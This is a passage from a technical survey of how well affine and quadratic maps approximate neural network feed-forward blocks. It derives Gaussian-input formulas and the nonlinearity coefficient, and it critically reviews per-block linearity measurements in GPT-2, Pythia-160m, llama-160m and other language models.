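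For a single Gaussian there is a shorter way to the same answer. Just as the affine coefficients are average first derivatives, the quadratic coefficients are average second derivatives. Let $a_k$ be the $k$-th row of $A$, written as a column, and let $H_k$ be the average Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) of output $k$. The best quadratic is

$$\hat g_k(x) = \bar g_k + a_k^\top(x-\mu) + \tfrac12\Big[(x-\mu)^\top H_k\,(x-\mu) - \mathrm{tr}(H_k\Sigma)\Big],$$

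$$H_k = W_1^\top\,\mathrm{diag}\big(W_{2,k}\odot\mathbb{E}[\varphi''(u)]\big)\,W_1,$$

with $W_{2,k}$ as the $k$-th row of $W_2$. The trace makes the quadratic part average zero. Written around the mean, the affine coefficients are the same as before, so the quadratic part adds to the affine fit without disturbing it. For ReLU the second derivative is zero everywhere except at the bend, where the slope jumps by 1, and its average is the probability density of $u_i$ at zero, $p(m_i/s_i)/s_i$. A ReLU unit thus contributes to the quadratic part only to the extent that its inputs fall close to the bend.

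### Gated units

In a gated block, a hidden unit computes $\varphi(u)\,v$ from two projections of the same input, $u = w_u^\top x + b_u$ and $v = w_v^\top x + b_v$. Its average gradient is

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(u)v]\,w_u + \mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)]\,w_v,$$

and a second use of Stein's lemma takes care of the first coefficient:

$$\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(u)v] = \mathbb{E}[v]\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi'(u)] + \mathrm{Cov}(u,v)\,\mathbb{E}[\varphi''(u)].$$

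Belrose and Rigg reach the same quantities through their master theorem, since $\mathbb{E}[\varphi(u)\,v\,x_j]$ has just the form it covers.

These formulas show roughly how much harder a gated unit is to approximate than an ungated one. Suppose that $u$ and $v$ are independent and standard normal, and that $\varphi$ is SiLU, as in Llama. The first coefficient is then zero, and the best affine map multiplies $v$ by the average gate, 0.21, which explains 12% of the variance. SiLU alone, on the same $u$, has an affine $R^2$ of 0.80. The best quadratic adds the term $\tfrac12uv$ and raises the gated unit's $R^2$ to 0.82. The affine $R^2$ depends a good deal on the mean of $v$. If that mean is 2 instead of 0, the unit behaves more like a rescaled SiLU and its affine $R^2$ rises to 0.65. Gated blocks should still look less linear than classic ones unless training has moved the projections away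 from this simple case.

### Inputs that come in clusters

A Gaussian mixture describes inputs that fall into several Gaussian clusters, for example one for each class of image. Let cluster $c$ have weight $\pi_c$, mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$, and let $A_c$ and $\bar g_c$ be the average Jacobian and the average output within it. The law of total covariance adds the covariance within clusters to the covariance between their means:

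$$C_{yx} = \sum_c \pi_c\Big[A_c\Sigma_c + (\bar g_c - \bar g)(\mu_c-\mu)^\top\Big].$$

The same law gives $C_{xx}$, and we then solve for $A$ as usual. This time $\Sigma$ does not cancel, and the best affine map is no longer the average Jacobian. Take a single ReLU whose inputs fall into two very narrow clusters of equal size, at $-1$ and $3$. Its derivative is 0 in the first cluster and 1 in the second, so the average is 0.5. But the line through $(-1, 0)$ and $(3, 3)$ has slope 0.75. The slopes differ because the average derivative leaves out how the output changes between the clusters.

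### Why the method stops at degree two

In principle, the derivation works for any degree, because the master theorem handles products of any number of inputs. But a polynomial of degree $n$ for $d$ neurons and $k$ inputs requires a table of $dk^n$ coefficients, which is about 348 billion at degree three with 768 neurons and 768 inputs. Belrose and Rigg conclude that degree two is the highest anyone can feasibly compute for networks of realistic width, and that their approach offers little by itself if the best quadratic is a poor approximation.

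Even a quadratic approximation is impractical to solve for directly when the inputs follow a mixture. As with a quadratic fitted to data, the covariance matrix of all the products of two inputs is too large. For $28\times28$ images it has about $9.5\times10^{10}$ entries. The time to solve a linear system grows with the cube of its size, and the size here grows with the square of the number of inputs $d$, so the time grows as $d^6$. Under standard normal inputs, different products are uncorrelated, so the matrix is diagonal and the system is easy to solve. For their digit classifiers, the two researchers therefore computed the quadratic under that assumption and then adjusted it by gradient descent on samples from the mixture, so their quadratics for images are not strictly in closed form.

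For a single Gaussian, the limit is less strict than $dk^n$ suggests. The formula for $H_k$ contains only the block's own weights and one average per hidden unit, and the pattern continues at higher degrees. Replacing $\varphi$ in each unit with that unit's own best polynomial of degree $n$, while leaving $W_1$ and $W_2$ unchanged, gives the best polynomial of degree $n$ for the whole block. This takes no more computation than running the original block. However, reading the polynomial rather than just evaluating it requires its coefficients in terms of the input coordinates, and writing these out becomes impossible at degree three.

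### Single neurons and the Hermite expansion

Since the units decide everything, it is worth asking how well a polynomial can imitate one of them. The convenient tool is the Hermite expansion. Ordinary powers are awkward to work with because they overlap: under a standard normal distribution, $z$ and $z^3$ have a correlation of 0.77, so adding a cubic term to a fit changes the linear coefficient. The Hermite polynomials

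$$He_0 = 1,\quad He_1 = z,\quad He_2 = z^2-1,\quad He_3 = z^3-3z,\ \dots$$

remove the overlap. Any two of them are uncorrelated, and $He_k$ has an average square of $k!$. One can write any function of finite variance as

$$f(z) = \sum_{k\ge0}\frac{c_k}{k!}\,He_k(z), \qquad c_k = \mathbb{E}[f(z)\,He_k(z)] = \mathbb{E}[f^{(k)}(z)],$$

where the last step is Stein's lemma applied $k$ times. The variance then splits into separate contributions from each degree, $V_k = c_k^2/k!$, and the best polynomial of degree $n$ has

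$$R^2_n = \frac{V_1+\dots+V_n}{V_1+V_2+V_3+\cdots}.$$

For ReLU with standard normal input, $c_1 = 1/2$ because the unit is active half the time, and $c_2 = p(0) \approx 0.399$. The total variance is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{2\pi} \approx 0.341$. The affine part contributes 0.25 and the quadratic term adds $0.399^2/2 \approx 0.080$, so the affine fit has the $R^2$ of 0.73 mentioned earlier and the quadratic fit has an $R^2$ of 0.97. The best quadratic is about $0.2 + 0.5z + 0.2z^2$. A cubic term would not improve the fit, since ReLU is $z/2$ plus an even function.

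GELU is smooth where ReLU has a corner, but this has little effect on the scores. Its variance is 0.346, with $c_1 = 1/2$, as for ReLU, and $c_2 \approx 0.423$. This gives a linear score of 0.72 and a quadratic score of 0.98.

The position of the input matters far more than the choice of activation function. If the mean of the input moves to $-2$, a ReLU unit is on for only 2.3% of inputs. Then $c_1 = \Phi(-2) \approx 0.023$, $c_2 = p(2) \approx 0.054$, and the output variance is 0.0057. The affine $R^2$ falls to 0.09 and the quadratic $R^2$ to 0.35, and it takes a polynomial of degree four to explain 88% of the variance. A line fits poorly because it has to stay close to zero for the 97.7% of inputs where the unit is off, so it can hardly rise where the unit is on.

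The last column of the table gives the average degree, which weights each degree by its share of the variance. The input has variance 1 in every row.

| Unit | Affine $R^2$ | Quadratic $R^2$ | Average degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, input mean 0 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.47 |
| GELU, input mean 0 | 0.72 | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| ReLU, input mean −1 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 2.32 |
| ReLU, input mean −2 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 3.99 |
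| $z^2$, input mean 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

### Many correlated neurons look more linear than one

A block adds up thousands of such units, and the sum need not be as nonlinear as its parts. Consider units with the same activation function, each with standard normal input, and let the inputs of any two have correlation $\rho$. The Hermite expansion gives the covariance of two outputs as

$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(\varphi(z_i),\varphi(z_j)\big) = \sum_{k\ge1}V_k\,\rho^k.$$

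At $\rho = 0.5$, the linear parts of two units have a correlation of 0.5, the quadratic parts 0.25 and the cubic parts 0.125. When one adds many units with equal weights, what they share accumulates and what is peculiar to each averages out. The units share mostly their linear parts. In the limit of many units, the affine share of the variance is

$$\frac{V_1\rho}{\sum_k V_k\rho^k},$$

which for ReLU at $\rho = 0.5$ is $0.125/0.1453$, or 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one unit. Ten units already reach 0.83. The quadratic $R^2$ in the limit is above 0.99.

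This also holds for activation functions other than ReLU. In *The Nonlinearity Coefficient A Practical Guide to Neural Architecture Design*, Philipp (2021) studies the average product of two unit outputs as a function of $\rho$, which he calls the covariance kernel. He proves that for a wide class of activation functions, the kernel is increasing and convex between 0 and 1, and its slope at zero is the squared slope of the best straight line. A convex curve rises further above its tangent as $\rho$ grows, so the linear share of a large sum is highest when the correlation is weak but positive, and falls towards the single unit's value as $\rho$ approaches 1. For ReLU at $\rho = 0.1$ the share is 0.97, but it takes many units to reach that value because the correlation is so weak. If the correlation is exactly zero, the outputs don't covary and the share stays at 0.73 however many units are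 added.

The signs of the output weights matter as much as the correlations. If $W_2$ subtracts one ReLU unit from another and their inputs have a correlation of 0.5, the linear parts partly cancel and the affine share falls to 0.64. The share also stays low when units that rarely fire are added together. With an input mean of $-2$ and a correlation of 0.5, it rises from 0.09 to only 0.28, even in the limit of many units.

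A block can therefore have a high linear $R^2$ even if every unit receives inputs on both sides of the bend in its activation function, because $W_2$ adds up units that respond to similar inputs. In principle, one can compute the block's $R^2$ exactly under Gaussian inputs. The variance that the affine map explains is the trace of $A\Sigma A^\top$, and the total variance comes from applying the same kind of series to every pair of hidden units, using each unit's coefficients and the pair's correlation.

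### The nonlinearity coefficient

An older measure of nonlinearity turns out to be closely related to these expansions. Philipp and Carbonell (2018), in *The Nonlinearity Coefficient*, define the nonlinearity coefficient (NLC) of a function $g$ on inputs with covariance $\Sigma$ as

$$\mathrm{NLC} = \sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top\big)}{\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}(g(x))\big)}}.$$

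The numerator of the NLC measures how far the output would move for a typical step through the input distribution if the function kept its local slope. The denominator measures how much the output actually varies. If the numerator is much larger, following the local slope would soon carry the output outside the range of values the function takes, so the local linear approximation can hold only over short distances. For an affine function, the two are equal and the NLC is 1.

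For Gaussian inputs, the square of the NLC is the average degree in the table above. To see this for a single unit, differentiate the Hermite expansion. The derivative of $He_k$ is $k\,He_{k-1}$, and a short calculation shows that the average squared slope is $\sum_k k\,V_k$. Dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{NLC}^2 = \frac{\sum_k k\,V_k}{\sum_k V_k}.$$

The same holds for a whole block after rescaling the inputs to have equal variance in every direction. For ReLU the result is 1.47, and Philipp and Carbonell list its square root, 1.211.

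Two theorems that Philipp proves at some length are easy to read in this light. The squared NLC of a function is the average of 1 and the squared NLC of its nonlinear part, weighted by the variance of the linear and nonlinear parts. And a function without any linear part has an NLC of at least $\sqrt2$, since its lowest possible degree is two. Together they imply that, for Gaussian inputs,

$$R^2 \ge 2 - \mathrm{NLC}^2,$$

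where $R^2$ is that of the best affine map. A block with a squared NLC of 1.1 is at least 90% linear. This is useful because one can estimate the NLC with ordinary backpropagation, without fitting anything.

There is no such guarantee in the other direction. Add a very fine ripple to a straight line, say $z + 0.14\sin(30z)$. The best line explains 99% of the variance, but the ripple is so steep that the squared NLC is close to 10. The NLC responds to how fast a function changes locally, and $R^2$ responds to how far it ends up from a line. The table contains a milder case: GELU has a slightly lower affine $R^2$ than ReLU but also a lower average degree, because the corner in ReLU spreads some of its variance over high degrees. (A third number invites confusion. Philipp and Carbonell also list a "linear approximation error" of 0.222 for ReLU. This is the power of the error divided by the power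 of the whole affine fit, including its constant. The fraction of variance unexplained for the same fit is 0.27.)

The two originally developed the NLC to predict, before training, which network designs would generalize. They sampled 250 fully connected architectures for each of three small datasets and found that the best test errors required an initial NLC of roughly 1 to 3. They also found that nonlinearity compounds with depth. For a randomly initialized network with 48 ReLU layers, multiplying the single-layer values gives a predicted NLC of $1.211^{48} \approx 9{,}800$, and the measured value was about 7,400. No low-degree polynomial could approximate such a network end to end, which is a good reason to approximate networks one block at a time. Skip connections, such as the residual stream of a transformer, reduce the compounding. In Philipp's theory of very wide random networks, the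 squared NLC is an average over all paths through the network, weighted by how much of the output variance each path contributes, and a path that skips the activation functions counts as 1. For trained networks, the theory usually overestimated the NLC, but its estimates remained highly correlated with the measured values.

### Expanding around a point instead

A Taylor expansion is the more familiar way to approximate a smooth function with a polynomial. It uses the derivatives at one point, whereas the least-squares polynomial uses their averages over the input distribution. *NN2Poly* (Morala, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2021) uses Taylor expansions to convert networks of any depth into polynomials. The method expands the activation function around zero, substitutes the weighted sum of inputs that reaches each unit, and collects terms, which gives one polynomial per unit in the first hidden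 layer. The next layer takes weighted sums of these polynomials, and the procedure repeats until the output.

This method requires no assumption about the distribution of the inputs, and it can be applied to networks with more than one hidden layer. The Gaussian derivation stops after one because the outputs of an activation function are not Gaussian. But the degrees multiply across layers, so cubic expansions in four hidden layers give a polynomial of degree $3^4 = 81$. Morala and colleagues therefore cap the degree at every layer, because they observed that the higher coefficients tend to be negligible.

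The more serious limitation is that a Taylor polynomial is accurate only near its expansion point. GELU's quadratic Taylor polynomial at zero, $0.5z + 0.4z^2$, is very accurate for small $z$ but gives 2.6 at $z=2$, where the true value is 1.95. Over standard normal inputs, its $R^2$ is 0.74, compared with 0.72 for the best straight line and 0.98 for the best quadratic. ReLU has no derivative at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there.

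To keep the expansion valid, Morala and colleagues constrain the network during training. They scale the inputs to lie between $-1$ and $1$ and require the absolute weights into each hidden unit to add up to 1. No unit in the first layer can then receive a value outside that range, and the same holds in later layers with an activation function such as the hyperbolic tangent. They trained two networks, each with three hidden layers of 100 units, on 500 noisy data points from the formula $4X_1 - 3X_2X_3$. For the constrained network, the polynomial's predictions closely matched the network's own. For the unconstrained one, the polynomial's predictions reached magnitudes on the order of 1,000, although the network's outputs stayed between about $-1$ and $1$. The constrained network also learned more slowly. That may be acceptable to someone who can choose how to train a small network, but the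 method is of little help with a language model that somebody else has already trained.

### Real activations are not Gaussian

The derivation assumes Gaussian inputs, which no trained network receives, and the rare transformer tokens with a few enormous coordinates are an extreme case. Belrose and Rigg accept that the assumption may not suit every application. They defend it because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, so using it assumes the least beyond those two facts. They also want to learn about the model rather than its training data, and they argue that a fit under this distribution cannot overfit to peculiarities of a particular dataset.

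A Gaussian fit describes how the block would behave on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and covariance as the real ones, whereas the linear $R^2$ defined earlier concerns the inputs the block actually receives. The network may well rely on structure in those inputs that a Gaussian leaves out. For example, when a ReLU's inputs are clustered at $-1$ and $3$, a straight line fits perfectly, so the true $R^2$ is 1. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance puts many inputs near the bend, where there are no real ones, and yields an $R^2$ of 0.86. The coefficients are less affected than the score, since the line derived from the Gaussian still explains 99% of the variance on the clustered inputs.

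The matrix in the affine formula keeps the form $W_2\,\mathrm{diag}(\cdot)\,W_1$ even for non-Gaussian inputs if, for each hidden unit, the average of $x$ given $u_i$ changes linearly with $u_i$. Each diagonal entry can then be estimated from data as $\mathrm{Cov}(\varphi(u_i),u_i)/\mathrm{Var}(u_i)$, whatever the distribution of $u_i$. There is also some evidence from untrained networks that Gaussian inputs are a reasonable substitute for real data. Philipp found that the NLC of randomly initialized, fully connected networks was about the same on three real datasets as on Gaussian inputs with the same mean and average variance. This result may not carry over to trained networks, because random weights mix many coordinates, which tends to make sums look Gaussian, while trained weights can single out a direction in which the data are far from Gaussian.

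Quadratics are more fragile. The best quadratic for ReLU under standard normal inputs gives about 25 at $z = 10$, where the true value is 10, and about 15 at $z = -10$, where the true value is 0. Such inputs practically never occur under a Gaussian, so these errors have almost no effect on the fit. In a distribution with heavier tails, a few such inputs can ruin the score.

Belrose and Rigg offer two remedies. One is to use a Gaussian mixture, which can follow the real distribution more closely and is manageable to compute, at least for the affine fit. The other is to start from the analytic polynomial and fine-tune it by gradient descent on real samples. The second seems especially promising for transformers, because the analytic solution already supplies coefficients in the low-variance directions where gradient descent is slowest. But the paper tests only image classifiers with a single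 hidden layer, in which the quadratics explained over 95% of the output variance, and leaves the feed-forward blocks of transformers to future work. Testing the Gaussian assumption on such a block would take little compute. One could calculate the average Jacobian from the weights, fit an affine map to recorded activations, and score both on the same held-out tokens.

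## How linear are the feed-forward blocks of language models?

*Of Non-Linearity and Commutativity in BERT* reports early block-by-block measurements of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT reads a whole passage at once and learns by filling in missing words. The paper fitted a linear map to each feed-forward block of the 12-layer version, using about 39,000 sentence pairs, and scored each fit with the corrected cosine described earlier. The blocks became less linear over the first three layers, stayed about equally linear until around the tenth, and then became more linear again.

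The researchers think this U shape means that layers close to the input and the output extract more linear features. They also found that swapping the first layer with the eleventh or twelfth left BERT with an accuracy of 62% or 70% on a language task, compared with 80% for the intact model. This suggests that the two ends of the network do similar work, but it doesn't show that they are linear, because nonlinear layers can be interchangeable too. The linear maps used to measure the U shape may not have finished training, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact scores.

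### A survey of 36 blocks

The most detailed evidence comes from Whipp's June 2026 preprint, which covers every feed-forward block of three small models that generate text one token at a time. All three have 12 layers and vectors of length 768. GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, from the research group EleutherAI, use the classic block with GELU, while llama-160m uses the gated SwiGLU block. The table gives each block's linear $R^2$, computed from about 15,000 tokens of Wikipedia text in sequences of 128. Whipp numbers the blocks from zero, so GPT-2's block 2 is its third.

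| Block | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| 7 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 0.27 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.56 |
| 11 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

Eight of the 36 blocks score 0.9 or more and eleven score below 0.5, so neither "nearly linear" nor "strongly nonlinear" describes feed-forward blocks in general. GPT-2 and llama-160m are least linear in their middle blocks, roughly like BERT. Pythia-160m's score is lowest at block 1 and then mostly rises towards the output.

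Whipp calls the profiles jagged because some almost perfectly linear blocks are next to strongly nonlinear ones. Most of the jumps come from six blocks: 1 and 2 in GPT-2, and 3 and 11 in each of the other two models. Without them, GPT-2's profile falls steadily from 0.79 to 0.22 before it recovers, and llama-160m's stays between 0.37 and 0.59 after block 0. The same six blocks also stand out in how many directions their linear part uses.

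### One dominant direction or broad linearity

The effective rank and the median per-feature $R^2$ help show whether each of Whipp's high scores comes from one dominant direction or from broad linearity.

| Block | Linear $R^2$ | Median per-feature $R^2$ | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, block 1 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 1 |
| GPT-2, block 2 | 0.996 | 0.16 | 1 |
| Pythia-160m, block 3 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 1 |
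| Pythia-160m, block 11 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4 |
| GPT-2, block 0 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 202 |
| llama-160m, block 0 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 193 |
| Pythia-160m, block 0 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 376 |

GPT-2's block 2 has the highest $R^2$ in the survey, although, as noted earlier, that score depends on one outlier feature. Pythia's block 0 has a lower overall score, but its affine map predicts most coordinates well and needs hundreds of directions to do it. Whipp groups blocks 3 and 11 of llama-160m with GPT-2's block 2.

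The two groups are not cleanly separated. Pythia's block 11 has an effective rank of only 4 but a median per-feature $R^2$ of 0.90. A map of very low rank can predict nearly all the output coordinates if one dominant direction in the output space has a component along each of them.

Whipp links the single directions to outlier features but does not explain why only some blocks have them. A plausible cause is the first token of each sequence. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that the norm of the residual stream in the smallest GPT-2 is more than ten times as large at the first position as elsewhere, except in the early layers and the final one. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that such extreme values also appear in the early layers of Pythia-160m and that the residual stream then carries them through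 the network. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them mainly to the feed-forward block of one layer. Together with the normalization before it, this block makes the affected token hundreds or thousands of times larger than the others.

A rare token of that size could produce a score like GPT-2's. In Whipp's data, one token in 128 comes first in its sequence. Suppose that a block's output on first tokens is always the same vector, 100 times as long as the typical spread of its other outputs. The difference between first tokens and the rest then makes up

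$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot\tfrac{127}{128}\cdot 100^2}{\tfrac{1}{128}\cdot\tfrac{127}{128}\cdot 100^2 + 1} \approx 0.987$$

of the total variance. An affine map that could only tell first tokens from other tokens would score 0.99 with rank 1, even if it were useless on the other 127 tokens of every sequence. This would also explain why the best affine map for GPT-2's block 1 has an $R^2$ of 0.95 but an average cosine similarity of only 0.65.

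Such a block need not be linear. Sun and colleagues found that the blocks that produce these large values in Llama 2 7B are approximately quadratic. But if the special tokens all have similar inputs, the fit only has to connect two clusters of points, which an affine map can do regardless of how the function behaves between them.

The positions of the six blocks fit this explanation fairly well. In Pythia-160m and llama-160m, they are an early block, which could create the large vector, and the last block, which could remove it. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that GPT-2 may also subtract the vector at its final layer, though GPT-2's last block is not among the six. However, there is evidence that feed-forward blocks don't create the large vector alone. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) attributes the largest growth of the first token's vector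 in GPT-2 Medium, from a length of about 500 to 3,600, to attention in layer 3. Refitting Whipp's maps without the first token of each sequence would show how much the high scores depend on it.

Pythia's block 0 is the clearest example of broad linearity, but its input depends only on the current token, so the block amounts to a lookup table with one entry for each item in the vocabulary. This is because Pythia's attention and feed-forward blocks read the same residual stream in parallel, and Pythia encodes position inside the attention block. In contrast, GPT-2 adds a position vector to the stream at the start, and its feed-forward block reads the stream after the attention block has added its output.

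An affine map with 768 inputs can match almost any 769 entries of such a table exactly. A few hundred common tokens make up well over half of ordinary English text, so most of the held-out tokens also occur in the fitting data. Repeated tokens could therefore account for part of the score of 0.92. Measuring how much would require holding out whole token types rather than the last fifth of the text.

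### Is linearity learned or built in?

Whipp concludes that linearity is "learned, not architectural", arguing mainly from a comparison of GPT-2 and Pythia-160m, which have the same width, depth and activation function (GELU). Block 1 scores 0.95 in GPT-2 and 0.45 in Pythia, and replacing it with an affine map harms Pythia far more. If GELU made blocks nearly linear, both should have scored highly.

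Blocks 5 to 9 are better evidence than this pair, in which GPT-2's score of 0.95 comes almost entirely from one direction. By the median coordinate, that GPT-2 block scores only 0.26, which few people would call nearly linear. Blocks 5 to 9 score between 0.22 and 0.40 in GPT-2 and between 0.71 and 0.84 in Pythia, an average gap of about 0.5, and Whipp does not list any of them among the blocks with a single dominant direction. The activation function, width and depth therefore do not determine how linear a block is.

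The comparison with llama-160m, a gated model, also suggests that sharing GELU does not make two models' profiles alike. Across the 12 blocks, the scores of Pythia-160m have a correlation of −0.23 with those of GPT-2, which also uses GELU, but 0.68 with those of llama-160m, which has a different activation function and a different kind of feed-forward block. Twelve blocks are too few to read much into the exact numbers, and the correlation with llama-160m falls to 0.46 without blocks 3 and 11.

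Architecture may still matter. GPT-2 and Pythia differ in how they encode positions and in whether attention and feed-forward blocks run one after the other or in parallel. Their training data also differs, since GPT-2 was trained on web pages and Pythia on the Pile, a mixed public collection. Whipp states that none of the three models saw Wikipedia during training, but the Pile includes it, so the survey tests Pythia on a more familiar kind of text. These influences can't be separated with only one trained model of each design. Pythia and llama-160m both use rotary position encoding, which rotates vectors inside the attention block according to their position, so the similarity between their profiles could have an architectural cause.

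Balogh favours an architectural explanation. In his experiments, replacing feed-forward blocks with affine maps harms GPT-2 Medium and Large less than Pythia models of comparable size, and he suspects that parallel attention and position encoding determine how much of each block's work is nonlinear. He also has trouble separating the effects of design from those of data, and his explanation doesn't fit Whipp's linear $R^2$ scores. These average 0.79 in Pythia-160m and 0.57 in GPT-2, so Pythia scores higher, at least at the smallest size, even though linearization harms it more. Architecture may well affect how much an error in approximating a block harms the model's performance, but that is separate from how nonlinear the block is.

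Balogh also gives a general reason to expect linear blocks. GELU is nearly straight for most inputs, and he argues that its small bends average out over thousands of hidden units. But averaging helps only if the units share their linear parts and the output weights do not cancel those parts. GPT-2's middle blocks have 3,072 hidden units each and still score below 0.5, so having many units is not enough to make a block linear.

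A rough calculation of GPT-2's linearity before training gives better support for the view that training shapes linearity. GPT-2's code draws the initial weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02. After normalization the input has a length of $\sqrt{768}$, so each hidden unit receives values with a standard deviation of about $0.02\sqrt{768} \approx 0.55$. For Gaussian inputs of that size, the Hermite expansion gives GELU a linear share of about 0.81, and random output weights leave the share of the whole block roughly unchanged. An untrained GPT-2 block should therefore score about 0.8. Training seems to have made most of GPT-2's blocks considerably more nonlinear, while block 0, at 0.79, has ended up close to the initial value.

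That calculation can't explain why GPT-2 and Pythia ended up so different. To find out, one would have to train the same design several times, changing only the random seed or only the data, and compare the profiles. One could also follow the scores of Pythia's 12 blocks from the random start to the finished model, because its developers published checkpoints from throughout training.

### How far to trust individual scores

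The general shape of each profile survives a change of text, as Whipp's tests on *Moby-Dick* and the book of mathematical puzzles showed. Model by model, the correlations with the Wikipedia profile were as follows:

| Text | GPT-2 | Pythia-160m | llama-160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moby-Dick* | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Mathematical puzzles | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Whipp fitted a new map for each text. The test therefore shows that if an affine map approximates a block well on Wikipedia, some affine map also approximates it well on a novel, but the two matrices could be quite different. Anyone who wants to interpret the matrix, or put it in the model permanently, would also need to know how well a map fitted on one text predicts the block's outputs on another. All three texts are English prose. The changes could be larger with computer code or other languages.

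Correlation is also a lenient test here, because scores vary so much between blocks of the same model. GPT-2's scores have a standard deviation of 0.26 across its blocks, so shifts of 0.05 hardly affect the correlation. Such shifts matter more to someone who wants to know whether a particular block scores 0.50 or 0.55.

When Whipp held out each fifth of the data in turn, the scores varied most for GPT-2's block 10, with a standard deviation of 0.062. They varied least for the most linear blocks, and GPT-2's block 2 scored 0.996 with almost no variation.

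Block 10 of GPT-2 shows that these figures understate the real uncertainty. Its average over the five parts was 0.434, although the main survey gives it 0.67. An unlucky split can't account for the difference. If five numbers have a mean of 0.434 and a standard deviation of 0.062, the largest of them can be at most

$$0.434 + 0.062\sqrt{4} \approx 0.56,$$

so the survey's value cannot be one of the five. The two runs must have used different tokens or different settings, and Whipp does not explain which. This affects one of the survey's descriptive claims, because GPT-2's return to partial linearity in the last two blocks is much weaker if block 10 scores 0.43. The comparison with Pythia in blocks 5 to 9 is safer, as the gaps there are mostly larger than this discrepancy.

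The small number of tokens matters less. With 12,000 tokens for the fit and vectors of length 768, applying the sample-size formula raises the lowest score in the survey from 0.22 to 0.27 and barely changes the highest scores.

### Larger and newer models

All the models in the main survey are very small by current standards. To check a larger one, Whipp measured two feed-forward blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, vectors of length 2,048 and SwiGLU blocks. The best affine maps had an $R^2$ of only 0.04 to 0.07, far below that of any block in llama-160m.

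Whipp doesn't state how many tokens these two fits used. If they followed the general procedure, the earlier correction for sample size puts the true scores between 0.12 and 0.23, so the blocks are still very nonlinear. Their scores are not far from the 0.12 that the Gaussian calculation gives for a single gated unit with independent, centred projections. A gated block can therefore score that low without having learned anything especially complicated. The higher scores in llama-160m, whose blocks have the same form, may be what needs explaining.

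Whipp treats the TinyLlama result as only a rough indication, which seems right because it covers just two of the model's 22 feed-forward blocks. Such a small sample can be badly misleading. In GPT-2, testing only blocks 1 and 2 would suggest that the feed-forward blocks are almost perfectly linear, while testing only blocks 7 and 8 would suggest the opposite. The TinyLlama result is therefore poor evidence that blocks become less linear as models grow.

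No published work, including surveys from 2025 and 2026, seems to report the linear $R^2$ of individual feed-forward blocks in a model larger than TinyLlama. Balogh fitted affine maps to feed-forward blocks in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters but reported only how the replacements affected perplexity. Erdogan and colleagues fitted maps in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 but replaced attention blocks instead.

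Work on transcoders offers indirect evidence. A transcoder is a wide network that imitates a feed-forward block using only a few active units at a time, so that people can interpret the units. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, lowered the reconstruction error by adding an affine path from input to output. They trained these transcoders on models as large as Google's Gemma 2 2B. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active hidden units in the feed-forward blocks of Gemma 3 4B and reduced the unexplained variance by adding corrections such as a linear path from the input. A linear component is therefore useful in newer models too, but neither study reports the score of the affine part alone, and Paulo and colleagues leave a comparison with a directly computed affine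 approximation to future work.

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) finds a matrix that reproduces a model's output for one input sequence. For a GELU unit, one can do this by holding the factor $\Phi(z)$ in $z\,\Phi(z)$ fixed at its current value, which turns the unit into multiplication by a constant. The constant changes with the input, so this works however nonlinear the unit is. The linear $R^2$ instead measures how well a single matrix approximates a block across all inputs, and the paper doesn't compute this for newer models.

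A survey of newer models would need to report more than the overall score. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (2026) found that a single direction dominates the covariance of the feed-forward activations in one layer of Qwen2.5-3B and two layers of Gemma 3 4B. Those layers could get misleadingly good scores, as GPT-2's block 2 did. The computation should be manageable, since 100 tokens per coordinate is about 410,000 tokens for a model with vectors of length 4,096.

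## How linear are attention, normalization and whole layers?

Whole transformer layers score much higher for linearity than the feed-forward blocks inside them. *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk et al., 2024) compared the residual stream before and after each layer in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models that generate text one token at a time. A single matrix per layer predicted the later stream from the earlier one almost perfectly, with a score of about 0.99. Taken at face value, this would mean that a matrix could do almost everything that attention, normalization and activation functions do together.

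The score is a variant of Procrustes similarity, which measures how closely a rotation can bring one set of points to another. The researchers collect the vectors before a layer in a table $X$ and those after it in a table $Y$, with one token per row. They subtract the averages and divide each table by the square root of its sum of squares, which gives $\tilde X$ and $\tilde Y$. Then

$$\text{score} = 1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde X A - \tilde Y\rVert^2.$$

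Ordinary Procrustes similarity restricts $A$ to rotations and reflections, but here $A$ can be any matrix, so it can undo the rescaling of $X$. Dividing $Y$ by its size turns the squared error into a share of $Y$'s variance. The score is therefore the $R^2$ of the best affine map, evaluated on the same tokens used to fit it.

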